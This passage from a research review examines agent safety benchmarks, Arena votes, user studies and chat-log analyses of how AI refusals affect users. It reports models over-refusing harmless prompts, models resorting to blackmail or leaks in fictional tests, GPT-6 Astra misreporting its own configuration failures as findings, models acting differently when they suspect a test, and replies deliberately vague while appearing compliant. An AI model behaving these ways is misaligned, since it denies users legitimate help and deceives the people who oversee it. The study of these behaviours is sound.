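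Across models, the share of harmless records recognised correlated with AgentHarm safety at 0.02 and with InjecAgent at 0.30. InjecAgent and AgentHarm, which both test how a model acts, correlated at −0.33. So a score for acting safely can't be replaced by a score for judging danger, or even by another score for acting safely. These results don't invalidate the benchmarks, which measure different things, but they do make it misleading to report any one of them as an agent's overall safety.

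Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm in their first seven models, which suggested that models better at recognising harmless behaviour were worse at refusing to do harm. The correlation disappeared when they expanded the sample to 18 models. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Claims about trade-offs between safety and helpfulness often rest on about seven models.

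*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* had already reported low agreement between four agent benchmarks on 12 models. Wang and colleagues also cite Bean and colleagues' 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks. The review covers problems of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

### Safety scores and task success

Wang and colleagues measured usefulness with τ²-bench, in which a model handles 40 retail tasks over several turns with a simulated user. They measured capability as the average of a model's scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. To adjust for capability, they removed the part of the models' safety and task-success ranks that the capability rank predicts, then correlated what was left.

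Capability correlated with task success at 0.60. After the adjustment, the correlations between safety and task success were −0.23 for AgentHarm, 0.16 for InjecAgent, and either 0.19 or −0.09 for R-Judge, depending on the formula. None of these was statistically significant.

This fits the dilemma but is weak support for it, because the comparison had only 19 or 20 models. With 18 models, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is at least about 0.62. The uncertainty interval for AgentHarm runs from −0.79 to 0.23, so it is still quite possible that models that complete fewer harmful tasks also complete fewer legitimate ones, even at the same level of knowledge.

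Wang and colleagues also ran XSTest to check whether the models that did well on AgentHarm were just refusing everything. Across 17 models, the correlation between AgentHarm safety and over-refusal was −0.01, similar to the near-zero correlation Al Hasan and Biswas measured between the two refusal errors. Two models with high AgentHarm scores did refuse many of the harmless prompts, Claude 3 Haiku 60% of them and o3-mini 30%. More capable models were somewhat less likely to refuse XSTest's plainly harmful prompts (a correlation of −0.32) and somewhat more likely to answer its harmless ones (0.21), but either result could be due to chance.

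After adjustment for capability, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with safety on a separate set of jailbreaks. Some correlation is expected because both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, and its size is uncertain because the sample includes so few developers. AgentHarm scores had almost no correlation (0.13) with whether a model resorted to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. Mistral Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%.

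Capability doesn't determine how safe a model is, either. Across a wider set of about 40 models, including newer ones, capability had a correlation of −0.16 with avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.34 with resisting jailbreaks. Among models with similar knowledge scores, safety differed a lot between developers. This suggests that a developer's choices affect safety a good deal, although each developer had only a few models in the set.

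None of this is a direct test of whether harm scores predict what users get. The user in τ²-bench is a program. Ren and colleagues' main results correlate jailbreak resistance and Chatbot Arena ratings with capability, but not with each other. A direct test would take harm-benchmark scores for many deployed models and correlate them with an outcome such as users' satisfaction or how many renew their subscriptions. It would also need a lot of models. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation ρ, the usual approximation for the number of models is

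n ≈ 3 + (2.8 / artanh ρ)²

which gives about 29 models for a correlation of 0.5 and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Few companies, if any, have comparable data on users of that many models.

### How well capability benchmarks predict useful work

The capability score is not a very good guide to usefulness. Its rank correlation of 0.60 accounts for only about 36% of the variation in the models' ranks on task success.

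Epoch AI, a research group, has tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and work. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, much as Ren and colleagues' capability score does. Epoch also gives models tasks from its own staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch scores each model on the share of requirements its output meets, using the same requirements it has for a human employee.

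In that round, the models' index scores were consistent with their performance at the work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Their index scores were also close, at 164 and 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the index. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra's average was also no higher than its predecessor's in October, so its benchmark gains may not have helped with this work at all, unless the tasks changed between rounds.

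With so few tasks, a couple of bad results could account for much of the 17-point gap, and one research group's work isn't typical of what people do with AI. Which model is more useful evidently depends on the work, since another work-based test, GDPx, ranked the two the other way round. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on its 206 tasks, which are from fields such as chip design, law and finance, although Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call the model bad at software engineering in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

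Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three earlier tests of this kind. They expect progress on the tests to go along with real usefulness, but point out that every task is a single fixed prompt. At work, people usually go back and forth about what they want. The tests also differed widely in difficulty. In February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval, which is mostly research and writing, and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, which covers freelance projects such as animation and interior design.

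Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected each of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that a model does 65% of the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Neither a harm benchmark nor a test of over-refusal would detect this kind of mistake.

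### Models that suspect a test

Models now often suspect that they are being tested, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute. A model may reply differently when it suspects a test, so test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in deployment. If suspicion makes a model more cautious, it will look safer in testing than it is in use, and perhaps less helpful. Requests taken from real conversations should be harder to recognise as tests than contrived borderline prompts, which are probably easy to recognise.

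## Arena votes and controlled user studies of refusals

Researchers have studied what people think of refusals by counting votes on a public website and by paying participants to rate replies. Benchmarks and training experiments don't measure these opinions.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena shows each visitor answers from two randomly chosen, anonymous models and reveals the models' names only after the visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. Visitors write their own prompts, so they encounter refusals incidentally, whereas benchmark designers write prompts to provoke them.

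*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) estimates the refusal penalty from 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch started with 57,477 and excluded multi-turn conversations, in which people might rephrase a request or try a jailbreak.

He then sorted the answers into five types. In an ethical refusal, the model declines for legal, moral or safety reasons. In a technical refusal, it declines because it lacks the information or the ability, for example when someone asks for today's gold price. In an ethical or technical disclaimer, the model raises the same kind of concern but attempts the task anyway. All other answers are classed as normal. A reply that declines and then offers a legal alternative still counts as a refusal.

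Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them, which matched his labels 88% of the time on answers it hadn't seen. He was the only human labeller. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same answers as a check, and when Pasch reviewed 50 of the disagreements, he sided with his own label on 49. The classifier then labelled all the answers in the collection:

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
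|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Some models write worse answers than others, so Pasch also ran a regression that controlled for the competing models, the length of their answers and how closely the answers matched the prompt. In that regression, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal lowered it by 21.

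Classifier errors probably make the penalty look smaller than it is. Some of the 2,655 answers that the classifier labeled as ethical refusals may be normal answers, which would win about 36% of the time. Removing them would lower the group's win rate below 8%. They can't make up much more than a fifth of the group, because the group's win rate would then be higher than 8%.

The reason ethical refusals do so much worse than technical ones is less clear. Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal seems to judge the user, while a technical one only admits a limitation. That may be true, but the two kinds of refusal also respond to different prompts. A model without live data that gives today's gold price is making the number up, and some voters will notice. Voters are therefore often comparing a technical refusal with a bad answer, but they may be comparing an ethical refusal with exactly the answer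 the user wanted.

### Which refusals people mind most

OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for categories such as violence, hate and illegal activity, flagged only 30% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal. The other 70% included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. This is one of the few estimates of mistaken refusals based on prompts people wrote for their own use, but it is rough because the tool can miss harmful prompts and flag harmless ones.

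Ethical refusals won 7% of votes and lost 55% on prompts the tool hadn't flagged, and won 11% and lost 43% on prompts it had. On prompts flagged as illicit, they won 15% and lost 34%, so voters penalized refusals less when the request was plainly wrong. The finer breakdown may be unreliable, because the published percentages for sexual and violent prompts are identical, as are those for two categories of illicit prompt, which looks like a copying error.

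Even on illicit prompts, refusals lost more than twice as often as they won, and many of those refusals were presumably correct. The refusal penalty alone is therefore not evidence that a model refuses too much. The difference in the penalty between flagged and unflagged prompts is more informative, because it suggests that voters penalize unnecessary refusals more than justified ones.

Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average win rate of 8%. Refusals closer in meaning to the prompt also did slightly better. Longer refusals tend to contain a reason or an alternative, but Pasch measured only length, so we can't tell from the votes which of the two people liked. For technical refusals, length made no clear difference.

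### A large penalty on a small number of answers

How much refusals lower a model's overall score depends on how often it refuses and how much people dislike each refusal. If a tie counts as half a win, normal answers in Pasch's data score 51.5% and ethical refusals 28.5%. A model that gives ethical refusals to 2.7% of prompts, the average in this collection, would therefore lose about 0.6 percentage points (0.027 × 23). Even if every one of those refusals lost outright, it would lose only about 1.4 points.

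The Arena ranking is a poor way to detect over-refusal. A slightly better writing style could easily make up for a percentage point lost to refusals, and the votes of people who send many borderline prompts have little effect on an average over everyone. A model's over-refusal rate will therefore be a weak predictor of its overall popularity with voters unless it refuses far more than its competitors.

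### LLM judges are kinder to ethical refusals

Developers often replace human voters with an LLM judge because it is faster and cheaper. In a second study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch gave the same pairs of answers to GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B and asked each model to pick the better answer or declare a tie. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o as judge and 27% with Llama, compared with 8% when people voted.

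These figures exaggerate the difference, because the judges declared far fewer ties than people did. When both models refuse, a person may consider the two replies equally useless, while a judge picks the one with better wording. But that can't be the whole explanation. If the judges had merely split ties evenly, losses would have risen as much as wins, whereas ethical refusals lost about as often with GPT-4o (50%) as with people (51%). Counting each tie as half a win gives a fairer comparison:

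| Who judged | Normal answers | Technical refusals | Ethical refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena visitors | 51.5% | 35.5% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 34.0% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.5% | 28.5% | 34.5% |

By this measure, the penalty for an ethical refusal is 23 points with people, 17 with Llama and 10 with GPT-4o. People preferred technical refusals to ethical ones, while both model judges rated ethical refusals higher. Pasch calls this a moderation bias, and suspects that safety training taught the judges to treat an ethical refusal as good behaviour. He had no access to that training, so this is a guess.

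If the judge in an automatic evaluation rates refusals more favorably than users do, the evaluation will make a cautious model look more useful than users find it. Training the model on the judge's ratings makes this worse, because the model learns to refuse more than users want and the next automatic evaluation will score those refusals well. A rubric can counteract this. For example, OpenAI's researchers told their judge to give a bare refusal the lowest helpfulness score.

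Human votes are clearly the better measure of user value, because Arena visitors vote on answers they wanted themselves. A model judge has no use for the answer, and its verdict may partly reflect the harm the answer could do to people. Pasch doesn't argue that the voters are right and the judges wrong. Both judges date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Refusals and market share

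A user who dislikes a refusal can switch to another company's model. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) studied how such switching affects competition, using data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They fitted a discrete choice model, which assumes that people pick the option they value most and infers what they value from their choices. Here, people choose whether to send a risky prompt and which model gives the best response, given that it may refuse.

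One study found that proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares than open-source models, but refused more often. These refusals gave weaker open-source models a chance to compete for risky prompts. If a regulator imposed the same moderation policy on all models, open-source models could lose that advantage, and the market might become more concentrated around proprietary ones.

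The result complicates the simple formula for a model's value, in which refusing a harmful request prevents the damage d. A refusal prevents little of that damage if the user then gets an answer from a more permissive model. A wrongly refused user also loses less if a second model's answer is nearly as good. The safety and usefulness of one company's model therefore depend partly on which requests its competitors' models will answer.

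These market shares come from votes by people who pay nothing and don't know which models they are comparing. Real customers have subscriptions and habits, and their employer often chose the product. Arena votes can't show whether users leave after a refusal, and conversation logs are better suited to finding out.

### Five ways to respond to the same question

Arena votes compare whatever the models happened to write, whereas researchers running an experiment can keep the question fixed and vary the type of refusal. Wester and colleagues compared several styles of denial in a 2024 study. According to Li and colleagues' work on types of refusal, people found brief denials more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant, than denials that gave information or redirected them. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) similarly concludes from several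 user studies that people generally prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, took three styles from Wester's study and added two more responses, so that they had five:

- **Direct refusal:** "I can't answer that."
- **Explained refusal:** the model declines and gives its reason.
- **Redirection:** the model declines and offers related, safer information.
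- **Partial compliance:** the model gives general information and leaves out anything specific enough to act on, without saying that it is holding back.
- **Full compliance:** the model answers completely.

The researchers recruited 480 people in the United States and gave each of them eight questions, with a motive to imagine for each one. For example, a participant might ask how to make fire without matches as a camper preparing for a trip, or as a criminal who may need to destroy evidence. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance. For half of the participants, the chatbot answered the questions with innocent motives and refused the others in one of four ways. For the other half, it did the reverse. Participants then rated each reply on scales from 1 to 7.

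These are the average ratings, calculated from the published regression:

| Response | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.38 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.96 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 2.59 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 1.70 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

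Compared with a full answer, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and partial compliance lowered it by 1.41. Partial compliance also increased frustration less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Explaining a refusal or offering an alternative helped much less than partial compliance. These results are encouraging for OpenAI's safe-completion training, which often produces answers that resemble partial compliance.

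Participants may have preferred these replies partly because the replies hide that they leave information out. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to make them appear cooperative while being deliberately vague, and they describe the result as an illusion of compliance. Participants rated these replies as slightly more transparent than refusals that openly gave a reason. The replies are clearly under-helpful, yet participants rated their helpfulness at about 4 out of 7. An honest version, which provides the general information and says what it leaves out, might score lower, but the study didn't test one.

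### Does the user's motive matter?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the motive had a negligible effect on how people saw the replies. Participants who imagined a bad motive still preferred a full answer, and even considered it more ethically appropriate than a direct refusal. The best predictor of satisfaction was how well the reply matched the participant's expectations. But participants rated that match in the same survey, straight after reading the reply, so the two ratings come close to measuring the same thing.

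In the study's published regression, direct refusals scored about 0.7 points higher on satisfaction when participants had a bad motive than when they had an innocent one, and explained refusals scored about 0.6 points higher. These differences include a separate penalty of 0.80 points for participants whose chatbot refused the innocent requests and answered the malicious ones. For partial compliance, the motive made no difference. The result for direct refusals doesn't support the study's claim that people with bad motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with innocent ones. The overall pattern agrees with the Arena votes, in which people minded refusals less when the request was plainly wrong. The effect is small compared with the gap of almost 3.5 points between a full answer and a direct refusal.

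The choice of questions also limits what the study can show about motives. The questions were meant to sound neutral, and included "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?" Refusing to answer them would be unreasonable whatever the asker's motive, since the answers are in school textbooks. The experiment therefore mostly tests over-refusal. It doesn't show that people would resent a refusal to explain nerve agents, or that developers can stop trying to detect bad intentions. The participants were also only pretending to have these motives, and the researchers couldn't check how seriously they took their roles.

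Zheng and colleagues compared these preferences with the behaviour of nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models used partial compliance less often than the other ways of refusing. The researchers also tested five reward models, which score replies during training, and GPT-4o as a judge. These scorers often ranked partial compliance last among the ways of refusing, and several ranked direct refusal first when the motive was bad. This fits the moderation bias in Pasch's data, although their rankings differed a lot from one scorer to another. Developers who train with such scorers may be teaching a model to refuse in the way people like least.

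### Preferring a false answer to none

Besides refusing for safety reasons, a model may decline to answer because it would otherwise have to guess. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people in the United States each judged replies to 18 questions. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and covered subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a true and a false answer to each question, and the researchers checked which was which.

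One group saw nine true and nine false answers. In the other four groups, refusals replaced either two or four of the answers. Each refusal read "I'm unable to answer that question". In two of these groups, the refusals also included a reason, which was that the system had found either too little relevant information or conflicting information.

In every group with refusals, people were most satisfied with true answers, then false answers, then refusals. On a scale from 1 to 5, true answers scored about 0.75 points higher than false ones, and false answers scored about 1.6 points higher than refusals, a gap about twice as large.

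Participants rated false answers as less accurate than true ones, but still moderately accurate, with averages of about 3.1 and 3.9 out of 5. The results therefore don't show that participants knowingly preferred falsehoods. They may have thought that a plausible answer was better than no answer, which is often reasonable when the answer is easy to check. But people who are only mildly suspicious of a false answer may act on it.

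Explanations helped only when refusals were rare:

| Refusals among 18 replies | Satisfaction without a reason | Satisfaction with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The second increase could be due to chance. Even after the first, satisfaction is below 2 out of 5, so giving a reason makes a refusal less annoying, but users still dislike it. "Rare" means one reply in nine, and "frequent" means two in nine. Nahar and colleagues based the "frequent" rate on how often one model refused a benchmark's harmless prompts. On Chatbot Arena, ethical and technical refusals together made up about one answer in 17, which is below even the "rare" rate. Based on frequency alone, explanations should be worth adding in most products.

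People also rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered, so the refusals did not increase their trust in its answers. They were right not to trust it more, because the refusals were randomly assigned and half of the remaining answers were false. A system whose refusals did prevent errors might earn more trust over time.

At the end, participants rated the whole system on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and said whether they intended to use it in future. These overall ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups, even though some groups had just seen four refusals and disliked each one. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others. These people were also worse at telling true answers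 from false ones, so a company that dropped refusals to please them would expose them to errors they are less likely than other users to catch.

A low rating for a refusal is thus weak evidence that the user values the product less. An evaluation based only on ratings of single replies will probably overstate the harm refusals do to a product, while one based only on overall impressions may miss it. Eighteen questions in about 17 minutes may also have been too few for the annoyance to build up.

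The refusals in this experiment were about missing knowledge, so they resemble the technical refusals on Chatbot Arena, which people disliked less than ethical ones. Explanations may help less with safety refusals, because a reason such as "This could help someone commit a crime" might seem like an accusation, whereas "I found conflicting information" isn't about the user. However, explained refusals did somewhat better than direct ones in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

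### Ratings with nothing at stake

Many visitors to Chatbot Arena come only to test models. They also see a refusal next to another model's attempt at the same request, so they know the refusal wasn't inevitable. A user of an ordinary chatbot sees only the refusal and might accept it, so the side-by-side format could exaggerate the penalty for refusing. It could also understate the penalty, because a visitor who gets one refusal usually has another answer to read, while someone who needs to fix a broken website and subscribes to only one chatbot doesn't.

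The paid participants in the two experiments read prepared replies to questions they hadn't written. They couldn't ask a follow-up after a vague answer or rephrase a question after a refusal, though rephrasing often works. None of the participants needed the fire or tax advice. If they had, they might have been angrier about the refusals, and angrier still about a false answer after acting on it. Immediate ratings don't capture that later reaction, so flattering and evasive replies can both score well.

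Nahar and colleagues warn that this is a problem for both training and measurement. Developers use human preferences to train models, and if people rate a confident guess above an admission of ignorance, the model learns to guess. To find out which reply helps, researchers could give people a task with a checkable result, pay them for getting it right, and randomly assign some of them a model that refuses, explains or gives a partial answer. They could then compare how many people succeeded with how satisfied they said they were.

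## Conversation logs: what users do after a refusal

A conversation log shows what someone asked, how the model replied and whether the person wrote again. Measuring the effect of a refusal also requires knowing what the same user would have done if the model had answered. In November, Kireyev (2026, *RAW*) published a method for estimating this and applied it to 15 models.

### Two public collections of chats

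Companies rarely release their logs, so Kireyev used two public collections. One is *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a million conversations with 25 models, collected between April and August 2023 on the free website that hosted Chatbot Arena. Kireyev used only the chats in which a visitor talked to a single model. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* warns that scripts may have submitted some prompts in batches. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the dataset's conversations as evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models.

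The other collection is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to share their transcripts. The first release had about a million conversations from 205,000 IP addresses, and Kireyev used a later release that runs to July 2025. Two automatic filters together flagged more than 10% of users' messages in the first release as toxic, and many users pasted in jailbreak prompts that were circulating online.

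WildChat's users are unusual in other ways. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared them with users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that they most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Even among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, 22% of WildChat chats were about creative writing, compared with 3.5% of Copilot chats. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that 39% of the larger WildChat collection consists of templated prompts, which look more like the work of programs than of people chatting. The most common templates mostly appear after September 2024.

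### Letting chance assign the refusal

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a prompt once and refuse it the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small open models 876 harmful prompts, five times at each of four randomness settings. At the setting that WildChat used, 13% to 24% of the prompts, depending on the model, got a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full answers. The models were especially inconsistent on requests for copyrighted text and very consistent on self-harm prompts.

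Kireyev treats this randomness as a natural experiment. In one example, two conversations with Vicuna-13B, an open model, began with the same request for a slightly more violent version of a speech that gangsters give to their younger brothers. One user left after the model refused, and the other wrote again after it answered. Either user might have done the same whatever the model replied, but if chance decides which of many such requests the model refuses, the average difference in what users do next is the effect of the refusal.

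The method has five steps.

1. An LLM judge labels the model's first reply as a refusal or not. Refusals for lack of ability count as well as refusals for safety.
2. Another model turns the user's first message into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for messages with similar content.
3. OpenAI's moderation tool scores how risky the message is. Kireyev keeps messages that score above 0.01, because refusals are concentrated there.
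4. The outcome is re-engagement, and even an empty second message counts.
5. The analysis compares refused conversations with answered ones, adjusting for the embedding and the risk score.

Let T be 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't. Let Y(1) be whether the user would write again after a refusal, and Y(0) whether the same user would write again after an answer. Kireyev estimates

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

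which is the average effect of the refusal in conversations where the model actually refused. If τ is −10 percentage points, then of every 100 refused users, ten fewer wrote again than would have done so after an answer. It isn't the effect that refusing every prompt would have.

### One pair, worked through

Only one of Y(1) and Y(0) is ever observed for a given conversation, so the method has to predict the other. Statistical models trained on other conversations estimate e, the chance that the model refuses a prompt like this one, and m₀, the chance that a user who sent such a prompt writes again after an answer. If p is the share of conversations in which the model refused and Y is what the user actually did, each conversation contributes

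- (Y − m₀) / p if the model refused, and
- −[e / (1 − e)] × (Y − m₀) / p if it answered.

The estimate of τ is the average of these contributions over all conversations. The second line corrects m₀ where its predictions are too high or too low, and gives more weight to answered prompts that the model might well have refused.

Kireyev's worked example is a prompt asking GPT-4 Turbo for a synopsis of an invented episode based on the film *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotises another into acting like a dog. The prompt began ten conversations, and the model refused it in nine. In this pool, p is 0.1632. In one refused conversation, m₀ was 0.293 and the user didn't write again, so the conversation contributes (0 − 0.293) / 0.1632, or about −1.80. In the one conversation where the model answered, the user didn't write again either. With e = 0.497 and m₀ = 0.371, it contributes about +2.24.

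This pair pushes the estimate slightly towards zero, because a user left even after getting an answer. Over all 36,410 conversations, the average is −0.134, a loss of 13.4 percentage points. The predictions can be rough. For the refused conversation in this example, e was 0.559, although the model refused that exact prompt nine times out of ten. Some errors like this don't matter, because in large samples the estimate is still right if either e or m₀ is accurate.

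### How many users leave

Kireyev tested 15 models, four of them on two pools of conversations each, which gives 19 estimates. He treats 13 as precise enough to interpret, each with at least 500 refusals and a 95% confidence interval no wider than 12 points before allowing for repeated users. The table's last two columns show the share of refused users who wrote again and the share who would have written again if the model had answered. Both are calculated from his published analysis of labelling errors.

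| Model and pool | Effect of a refusal, in points | 95% interval | Would have written again | Wrote again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (WildChat, risky) | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 | 34% | 17% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (WildChat, risky) | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 | 28% | 14% |
| Vicuna-33B (LMSYS) | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 (WildChat, risky) | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 | 31% | 21% |
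| GPT-4o (WildChat, general) | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 | 18% | 10% |
| Vicuna-13B (LMSYS) | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 | 30% | 22% |
| GPT-4o-mini (WildChat, risky) | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 | 15% | 10% |
| Koala-13B (LMSYS) | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, risky) | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 | 10% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini (WildChat, general) | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 | 3% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (WildChat, risky) | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 | under 2% | under 2% |
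| Llama-13B, base model (LMSYS) | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (WildChat, risky) | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 | 25% | 33% |

Seven of the 13 estimates show a clear loss of 3 to 17 points. They cover six models, because GPT-4o appears twice. In these seven estimates, between a quarter and a half of the users who would otherwise have written again did not do so after a refusal. The other six estimates show no clear effect.

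The lack of a clear effect for GPT-4.1-mini doesn't mean that its users didn't mind being refused. Fewer than 2% of the refused users would have written again even if the model had answered, so a refusal could drive away very few people, and the interval is compatible with a loss of more than a third of them. All of that model's chats date from April to July 2025, when templated prompts were common in WildChat. A script that submits one prompt and collects one reply won't send another prompt, whatever the reply is.

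For the three GPT-4 versions, the drop in re-engagement per refusal shrank from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points. The intervals overlap so much that this trend could be due to chance, and the users and their requests changed over the same months. The versions also refused different shares of the prompts in their pools (4%, 16% and 9%), so refusals lowered re-engagement across each whole pool by about 0.7, 2.2 and 0.9 points. By that measure the November 2023 version was the worst of the three, although its drop per refusal was smaller than the original GPT-4's.

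Each GPT-4o refusal lowered the share of users who returned by 7.6 percentage points on general traffic and 2.9 on risky traffic. Kireyev concludes that the effect of a refusal depends partly on who is using the model. That is very plausible, but these two figures are weak evidence for it. The difference could be due to chance, and the "general" estimate leaves out every prompt with a risk score of 0.01 or less. The gap is also smaller in relative terms, since refusals drove away 42% of the users who would otherwise have returned on general traffic and 29% on risky traffic.

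As with Arena votes, refusals carry a large penalty but are too rare to have much effect on the average across a model's traffic. In the general sample of 14,848 conversations, GPT-4o refused 540 risky prompts. Each refusal raised the chance that the conversation ended by 7.6 percentage points, so refusals ended about three in every thousand conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found refusals even rarer, at about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat.

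### Why the raw comparison misleads

Comparing refused users with the others in the risky pool, without adjustment, would greatly overstate how many users some models lose by refusing. Users whom Koala refused were 21 points less likely to write again than its other users, but the gap is only about 3 points after adjustment. Koala mostly refused prompts whose senders tended to leave anyway, perhaps because they were trying out a single provocation. For GPT-4o-mini on risky traffic, the adjustment changed the estimated effect of a refusal from +2 to −4.9 points.

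Adjusting for risk alone isn't enough. When Kireyev paired prompts by risk score without considering their content, a request for Python code to "destroy world" was matched with an exam question about the facial nerve. Koala's loss is 16 points with this matching, and 10.6 when the paired prompts must also be similar in content. The drop from 21 to 3 therefore depends on the main method being right, and Koala's true loss could well be higher than 3.

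Llama 2 was the strictest model in the study and also had the highest over-refusal rate in the original XSTest comparison. Its 13-billion-parameter version refused 68% of the risky prompts, and for nearly half of them the predicted chance of refusal was above 90%. This left too few answered prompts of the same kind to compare with the refused ones. The estimated loss was 24.5 points, with an interval from 13 to 36, so refusals probably did drive users away, but Kireyev excluded the model because the size of the effect was so uncertain. The method therefore works worst on the models that refuse most predictably, whose makers have the most reason to use it.

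### Users who write again to try again

GPT-3.5 Turbo has the only sizeable positive estimate, which on its face means that refusals kept users in the conversation. To find out why, Kireyev had an LLM judge read the messages users sent after a refusal. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of these messages were empty. An empty message makes the model generate another reply, and in a spot check that reply often contained what the model had just refused to write. Of the messages with text, 78% repeated the request or tried to get around the refusal.

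Many of these conversations came from the same persistent people. When Kireyev compared only prompts from different IP addresses, a matching estimate of +7.0 fell to +1.9, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Retrying was common with the other models too:

| What the user's next message did | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated, reworded or refined the request | 58% | 83% |
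| Tried a jailbreak or other pressure | 20% | 7% |
| Changed the subject | 10% | 8% |
| Complained | 8% | 1% |
| Thanked the model or made small talk | 3% | 1% |

These figures leave out empty messages and a small remainder. They suggest that most people who stay after a refusal haven't accepted it. Kireyev regards his estimates of the loss as conservative because some users counted as retained are only arguing with the model. But the measure doesn't credit satisfied users who leave after an answer, and it counts a successful jailbreak of a correct refusal as a good outcome.

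The wording of the refusal may matter. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, refusals shorter than the median of 349 characters led to a drop of 16.6 points, compared with 9.6 for longer ones. The intervals overlap, but the difference is in the same direction as in the Arena votes, where longer ethical refusals lost less often.

### How much was really left to chance

Most refusals in these logs were not random. For Vicuna-13B, only 61 of the 537 refused prompts had a close match in both content and risk among the answered ones, and even close matches can differ in ways that matter. For example, one pair matches a request for "something bad" to say while cursing at neighbours with a request for "something harmful" to say while destroying someone's house. The main estimates therefore rely heavily on statistical adjustment. They will be biased if the embedding misses a feature of the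 prompt that affects the model's response, such as a subtle jailbreak, and the people who write such prompts also behave differently afterwards.

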